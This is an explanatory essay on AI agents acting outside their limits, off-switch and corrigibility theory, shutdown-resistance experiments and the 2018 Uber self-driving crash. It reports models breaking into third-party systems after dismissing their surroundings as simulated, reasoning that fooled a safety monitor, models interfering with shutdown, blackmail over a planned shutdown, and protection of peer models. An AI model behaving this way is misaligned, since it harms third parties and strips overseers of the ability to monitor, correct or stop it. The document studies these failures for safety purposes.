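| What had little effect | Strong but inconclusive signs of a real system | A real company's name, in most re-runs | Further proof that the company was real |
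| What stopped the attack | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | A clear statement that it had no permission |

An operator would need a different fix for each model to prevent a repeat. Telling Opus 4.7 that the internet was real would not have helped, because it already had that information.

### Newer models in a replica

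To see whether later models would behave the same way, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the outside world. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

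Anthropic warns against taking these rates at face value. The auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. The newer models also did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The auditor's messages may have revealed the simulation. If so, the models had good reason for their conclusion, and their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

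The results are better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusual than that Claude models are steadily improving. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did severe harm in 21% and 22% of runs, less often than either of the two newer models, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12%. Anthropic has reservations about using the test to rank its models precisely. The trend looks clearer in ordinary coding tasks that a model could finish only by crossing its sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

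Researchers also disagree about what an improvement would mean. Mythos 5 had been involved in a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. Recognising a test can make behaviour better or worse. A line describing a task as a benchmark had made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat less, but in Anthropic's replica the harm came from models that had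 dismissed their surroundings as fake.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Its September interpretation goes against its own interest, so it is easier to believe than its statements about how much its newer products have improved. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, for an initial eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a different METR document, from October, that is easy to mistake for those findings. It is based only on Anthropic's internal report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

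### What a stated belief is worth

Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it fits Mythos 5. The belief "This is only a simulation" would have justified its attack, but when Anthropic weakened that belief, the model continued the attack as before. A reader could not have discovered this from the transcript alone, because the sentence appears before the attack and seems to explain it.

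AISI found the same pattern in its own incident. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

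Written reasoning can still affect what a model does. The research model backed off in every re-run when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real, but never when the inserted sentence called the internet a simulation. Its written reasoning strongly influenced its actions, no matter how poorly that reasoning reflected the evidence that had led to it. In Mythos 5, the connection between reasoning and actions was much weaker. Only an experiment can show how strong that connection is in a given model.

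Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitoring system designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the system flagged about 50%. The check that Claude Code runs on each action would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions. But it would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked so much like an ordinary exercise, so ignoring what a model writes doesn't fully solve the problem.

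### Who is responsible for a "rogue" agent?

News reports and politicians often call agents like these "rogue". The word suggests someone who chose to break away from their superiors, and critics say it hides the companies' responsibility. The most prominent critic is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. In September 2026 he described human-sounding language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, also reports his warning that accountability lies with the human operators. Medsker and Virmani had objected to the phrase "autonomous behaviour" on similar grounds.

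Ferguson's comparison partly fits these incidents. People told Claude to break into something, left the connection open, and switched off the safeguards. But nobody told it to enter a security company's database. In the same kind of exercise, Sonnet 5 did severe harm in 12% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%. The instructions can't explain that difference, so it must come from the models, and an investigator who asked only who gave the order would miss it.

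AISI (2026) similarly argues for studying both the test environment and the model. A test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, and the institute has tightened the controls on its own. But people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised, often outside any such environment, so it also matters why a model ignores the limits it has been given.

Developers can be responsible for their models' dispositions. Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made the bias worse. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly lower. It now calls this a mistake.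 In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat. That version attacked a simulated outside platform in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did so.

A car with defective brakes is also a tool. Investigators examine the brakes, and the manufacturer is often liable because of what they find. "Rogue" is a poor word for these models because it suggests that the explanation ends with the agent. In Mythos 5's case, part of the explanation is a choice about which version to release.

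Regulators have begun to test AI developers' liability. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of September, one day after technology leaders signed a voluntary agreement on AI at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation also covers METR and reportedly concerns safety controls, consumer data and agents that operated outside their sandboxes. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

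A Senate subcommittee used the disputed word "rogue" in the title of its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that agents do not act independently of their creators, but that hacking laws are badly suited to holding anyone liable for what agents do. The main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Nobody at Anthropic intended to enter the security company's database, and Mythos 5 is not legally a person, so any intentions it had would not count.

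## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to accept correction

An off-switch can prevent harm that lawsuits and fines only address afterwards, provided the machine doesn't interfere with the switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a robot sent for coffee has a reason to stay switched on even if it has no survival instinct.

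*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a robot would have a reason to leave its off-switch working. The robot is an agent in both senses, and its goal is to do what is best for one person, its principal. It does not know exactly what she wants, and she cannot write it all down.

### Why waiting pays

Suppose the robot is tidying her study and finds a box of old papers. It can throw the box out without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to let it go ahead or switch it off. There is an 80% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to her, and a 20% chance that she needs them, in which case losing them is worth −20. She knows whether she needs them, but the robot knows only the odds.

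| | Papers are rubbish (80%) | She needs the papers (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting because she stops the robot only when the papers matter.

The same reasoning applies to any action if the person chooses well. Let U be the action's value to her. A robot that decides alone must make one choice to cover every possibility, so it gets either the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. If she decides, the result is the larger of U and 0 in each separate case:

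average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

The left side is never smaller, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0. It is strictly larger whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action helping her and some to it harming her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average. Here, her use of the switch gives the robot information about the box.

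A random event carries no such information. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of what was in the box, waiting for the lightning would be worth only 2, half the value of acting. The robot therefore has a reason to protect its switch from lightning but not from its owner.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot were 99% certain that the papers were rubbish, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. The model also includes no penalty for asking. If interrupting her reduced the value of waiting by even 0.3, the confident robot would do better to act without asking.

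### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability p, whatever is in the box. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 20 × p = 8 − 12p

This is more than 4 only when p is below one third. Above that, a robot whose only goal is to serve her interests will throw the box out without asking.

The kind of mistake she makes also matters. If she approves everything, she gives no protection, so waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. Claude Code's users, who approve nearly every permission request, may be close to this case. If she always saves the papers she needs but refuses half of the good requests, waiting is again worth 4.

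Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

P(she allows the action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures how unreliable she is. When it is close to zero, she nearly always chooses correctly, and when it is very large, she chooses almost at random. At β = 10, she allows the robot to throw out rubbish 73% of the time and needed papers 12% of the time, so waiting is worth about 5.4. At β = 20, those figures are 62% and 27%, and waiting is worth only 3.9, so the robot acts alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

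A robot is sometimes right to act without waiting for a person's approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch. But in their model the robot estimates how reliable the person is. If it wrongly puts a competent adult's error rate at 40%, it will not wait for her approval either.

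### A robot that is sure of its goal

A robot that is certain the papers are rubbish expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − p) from waiting, where p is the chance that the person wrongly stops it. It prefers to act if there is any chance of a mistake, and is indifferent if there is none. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, under several models of human error, that a robot overseen by a fallible person leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain.

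This describes most agents trained by reward. The racing boat that circled its lagoon had learned from a score, and nothing in its training led it to treat the score as a possibly mistaken guess about what OpenAI wanted. If someone had given the boat an off-switch it could disable, the score would have given it a reason to do so.

Designers could try to make robots less certain, but a robot with no idea what its owner wants cannot tell which plan to propose to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but eventually makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their robot can learn about the person's wishes only from her use of the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and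 then decide for itself.

### When the robot's doubts are the wrong ones

Uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. Suppose a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the robot values the loss of needed papers at +20. The robot still doesn't know what is in the box, and it still treats her refusal as evidence that she needs the papers. But because of the error, that evidence gives the robot more reason to throw them out.

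*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small example of such a sign error. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals from her behaviour.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, its software has the sign wrong and gives the disastrous outcome a value of +54. The faulty robot then takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This leads to disaster in 5% of cases overall, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the robot could gain in the other cases. Letting the person order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey.

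The result changed when Carey wrote obedience to the command directly into the program. The person could then get the safe action from a working robot and shut down a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on everything the robot believes about human values. But the average became negative again when the faulty robot could avoid the situations in which the command applied.

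One could reply that a robot should also be uncertain about whether its programmers made mistakes. Carey answers that nobody can compute with every possible value and error, so designers will have to take shortcuts, which may contain their own errors. An off-switch is for occasions when other precautions have failed, so any argument that the robot will obey because those precautions are sound has a serious weakness.

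### What the robot knows and the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that without this assumption, even a robot that shares a perfectly rational person's goals may do better by sometimes acting without asking.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained a piece of code that works on one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

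| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from the question. Her best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where a crash would lose more than a success would gain, and agree on version 2.0. The average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

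Giving the person more information does not always restore the assistant's incentive to ask. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Her extra knowledge lets the two divide the work better, with the assistant asking less often.

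Garber and colleagues also show that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. In the file example, it only has to tell her which version the code is for. She would then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, which is higher than the average from acting without asking. But they found that an assistant that can communicate only part of what it has observed may defer less than one that can communicate nothing. A coding agent that has read a thousand files can rarely fit everything relevant into a one-line request for approval.

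### Making an agent indifferent

An older approach tries to make an AI indifferent to whether someone stops it, rather than relying on its interest in a person's judgement. Armstrong (2010) considered how to do this in *Utility indifference*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) developed the idea in *Corrigibility* and introduced the field's term, "corrigible", for a machine that tolerates or assists correction. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, builds other machines only if those also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work.

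A simple reward for shutting down fails. If it is smaller than what the agent expects from its work, the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If it is larger, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by alarming people. The indifference method adds a correction that always makes up the difference:

correction = expected value of working on, if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down, if somebody does

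Suppose the agent expects 100 from its work and shutdown is worth 0. The correction makes up the difference, so it is 100. If the agent finds more work and expects 150, the correction rises to 150. The agent would not give up even one unit of work to change the chance that somebody presses the button, and it shuts down once somebody does.

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent ignores what pressing the switch implies about its mistakes. The advantage is that the method works even if the agent is entirely wrong about what people value. Soares and colleagues had doubted early on that uncertainty about values would be enough to make an agent accept correction. They imagined an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

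However, they found two faults in indifference. One is that the agent has no reason to give up anything, however little, to make the machines it builds obey the button. If it writes software for a building site's cranes, for instance, it won't take even a minute to write a shutdown command for them, because the correction compensates it for whatever goes wrong after the button is pressed.

The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose it gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the agent's button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected value of continuing to work is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so building the arm looks twice as good as watching, although it has no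 effect on the coin.

Carey tried a simple form of indifference in his own example and found it brittle. The robot allowed shutdown if avoiding the button brought a trivial loss, but a trivial gain was enough to make it avoid the button.

### Can a useful agent leave the button alone?

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) argues that these difficulties are not limited to one method. He proves that, under conditions that mostly look harmless, an agent that has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. The agent will leave the button alone only if it has no such preference, and a useful agent will usually have one.

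Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4. It must then prefer the short run to a long run with 3 facts, and prefer a long run with 5 facts to the short run. So for each short run, there is at most one long run to which the agent is indifferent. In at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs, then, it prefers one run to the other and has a reason to influence how long it runs. Thornley also proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the shutdown button later, and patience is much of what makes an agent useful for long tasks.

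Thornley drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Someone may be unable to choose between a job in Paris and one in Rome, and remain unable after the Paris employer adds £100 to the salary. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made her prefer Paris. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would try to discover 5 facts rather than 4 in either a short run or a long one, but would not prefer either length.

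In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes both the diagnosis of the shutdown problem and the proposed solution. He argues that Thornley's proof describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. As in the off-switch game, a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will give it weight. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to.

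Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on small grids while choosing at random between short and long runs. The agents scored close to the maximum on the researchers' measures of usefulness and neutrality, but usefulness meant doing well for whichever length the agent had chosen. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while one that always picks the long run gets 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

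Thorstad is right that an agent with roughly decent goals would have a reason to obey. His argument helps less with a fault like Carey's sign error, where the mistake that makes someone want to press the off switch also removes the agent's reason to respect it. He replies that an agent can be far from perfectly aligned and still care enough about people to heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. None of these proofs can show how often the two failures occur together in real systems.

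Another proposal, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), applies a strict order of priorities to a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this method does not require the agent to be uncertain about what people want. The method does require designers to specify the priorities correctly, including what counts as a working off-switch.

### Language models told to stop

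In 2025, researchers began to test what language models do when a shutdown interrupts their work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that the machine would shut down before the model could finish. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could continue.

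According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over every other instruction. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules. At worst, a model interfered with the shutdown in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

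Other experiments threatened the model with replacement or gave it a more personal conflict. Thorstad recounts one in which Anthropic's Claude 4 responded with blackmail after reading fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists later findings in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, often with no explicit incentive.

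Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that unclear instructions, rather than self-preservation, explain the result of the maths experiment. The user had asked for the problems to be solved but had also announced a shutdown that made this impossible, without saying which mattered more. The researchers ran a similar test 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted any hesitation as a failure to comply. The model complied in 7% of runs with the original instructions and 84% when told in advance to accept a shutdown. When told clearly that the shutdown took precedence, it complied every time, even if a newer model was going to replace it. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after the maths was finished.

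Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment is better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of a drive to survive, though it does not rule out a mild preference for survival. A critic replied in the comments that this misses the point. The worrying theory predicts that a machine will resist shutdown because shutdown gets in the way of its task, even if it has no survival instinct. On the critic's account, this is what happened, and clear instructions merely outweighed the machine's reason to resist.

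The two sides largely agree on what the models did, and Russell's coffee robot would have done the same. The departure from what people wanted began with instructions that left out a priority their writers could have included. That is reassuring about the models' motives but less reassuring about our ability to switch them off, because someone who needs to stop an agent in an emergency cannot go back and improve its original instructions.

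### How newer models respond

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven more recent models by inserting a request to stop into recordings of agents at work. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases in all three settings.

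These figures look far better than those from 2025, but they come from an easier test. The models only had to respond to a request, and the test did not examine whether they would interfere with a shutdown already under way. The results also do not show how much of the improvement came from training, because the instructions named a trusted operator and listed stopping as an available action, which removed much of the ambiguity that Google DeepMind had identified. In a smaller test without these instructions or the signature check, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and that of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 3.9% to 29.1%.

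Some of that caution was sensible. When Biyani and colleagues hid false stop requests in files that the agents read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. A command that anyone could have planted is poor evidence that the work is doing harm, a little like the lightning in the off-switch game. A signature shows that the request came from the person whose judgement matters.

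Yet in the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. About a quarter of all failures in those sessions came with the explanation that the task should come first. Other models misread the request. After being told that it had used 95% of its text budget and must stop immediately, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

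## The 2018 Uber crash: a human as the safety backup

An off-switch is useful only if somebody is ready to use it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which she could do at any moment by braking or steering.

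The car was a Volvo with a driving system that Uber was still developing. The system was an agent in the technical sense, because it sensed other road users and steered and braked to complete a route without hitting them. Uber was its principal. Herzberg, like the tenant whom the robot vacuum woke at midnight, had no say in the system's objective. Vasquez was a human on the loop.

### The last six seconds

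The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | Vasquez looks down |
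| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg; car at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
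| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System registers an emergency and holds off braking |
| 1 | | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel; car at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg about 350 feet away and tracked her until the impact, but the software repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

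The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Each time the classification changed, it also discarded the object's past positions, leaving a single position from which it could not determine direction. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, and a few successive positions would have shown which way she was heading.

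"Pedestrian" does not appear in the table because the software never classified her as one. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still work out from someone's speed that they were crossing, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

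Uber's software designers did not account for jaywalkers, although the company knew that people jaywalk. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones.

### Smooth driving against stopping

The system was designed to move the car smoothly. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s², about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and its braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision would take more than that, the system treated it as an emergency and did not brake for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but the system did not warn her that the second had begun.

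If the hazard was still there afterwards, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it just sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms. The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents over the previous 18 months, though needless braking may not have caused those collisions.

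The limit on how quickly braking could build up probably mattered as well as the delay. At 5 m/s² per second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later quadrupled the limit on braking build-up, cutting the time needed to reach the maximum to about a third of a second.

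The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car was driving itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the 20 cases the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre that recreated the crash with a dummy found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

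This was misspecification, since the system followed the limits and the delay that engineers had written into it. The braking rules gave weight to a smooth ride but none to making an unavoidable crash less severe, much as the household robot's score counted cleaning but not cooking. Engineers notice a false alarm every time the car jolts, but they may drive for years before they see the harm caused by a missing emergency stop.

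### The operator and her employer

Vasquez had time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg was clearly visible under the streetlights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. A lap earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was reading a work messaging program on a second phone.

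The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

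Uber could have caught the problem months earlier. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported an infraction. Even these occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars but removed a colleague who would probably have objected to the operator watching a television show.

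The day after the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads, and it closed its Tempe operation that May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking stayed active, Uber had removed the one-second delay, and the software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed. When Uber replayed the crash with newer software, the system began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was an easy test because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, but it shows that the company had been able to fix the fault. Uber agreed to sell the division to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020.

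Vasquez was the only defendant in the criminal case, as prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. They charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that an accident was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

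### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a job like Vasquez's in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers of these plants automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator typically has to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs.

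People are badly suited to both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and because someone who has not been controlling the process must first work out what is going on. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse, since its operator gets less practice and has less reason to watch it.

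Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The crash happened 39 minutes after she reached the public road. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm must monitor for rare faults, although someone must then notice if the alarm breaks. Uber's system delayed its alarm until a fifth of a second before impact.

Bainbridge's argument applies to Uber's design, however one judges Vasquez's conduct. The main objection is that Bainbridge shows only that the job is difficult. Airlines have automated far more since 1983, and flying has become much safer. Her article also explains why attention drifts, which is different from choosing to stream a television show. But airline pilots work in pairs, train regularly for failures, and often have minutes to respond, while Uber relied on one person who had a few seconds.

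### A gap in responsibility, or too much for one person?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience undermine how we usually assign blame. We hold people responsible for a machine if they can foresee what it will do and can control it. If a machine rewrites its own rules as it learns, neither the manufacturer nor the operator may be able to foresee or control its behavior. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

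Little of the Tempe crash falls into that gap. Machine learning may help explain why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but people chose to have the software discard her past positions and delay braking, and to switch off the Volvo's own automatic braking. The main objection to Matthias is that someone who releases a machine knowing it is unpredictable can be responsible for taking that risk, as the owner of an unpredictable dog is when it bites. This applies to the misclassification too, because Uber's engineers expected errors from an unfinished system and put a person in the car for that reason.

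The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

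The outcome in Tempe fits this pattern, since the courts punished the operator and not the company. Vasquez arguably had more control than Elish's idea requires. She could have stopped the car, had promised to watch the road, and broke a rule she knew, so blaming her is not in itself a mistake. The idea is more useful for explaining why the blame stopped with her when the NTSB had found that Uber's decisions also contributed to the crash.

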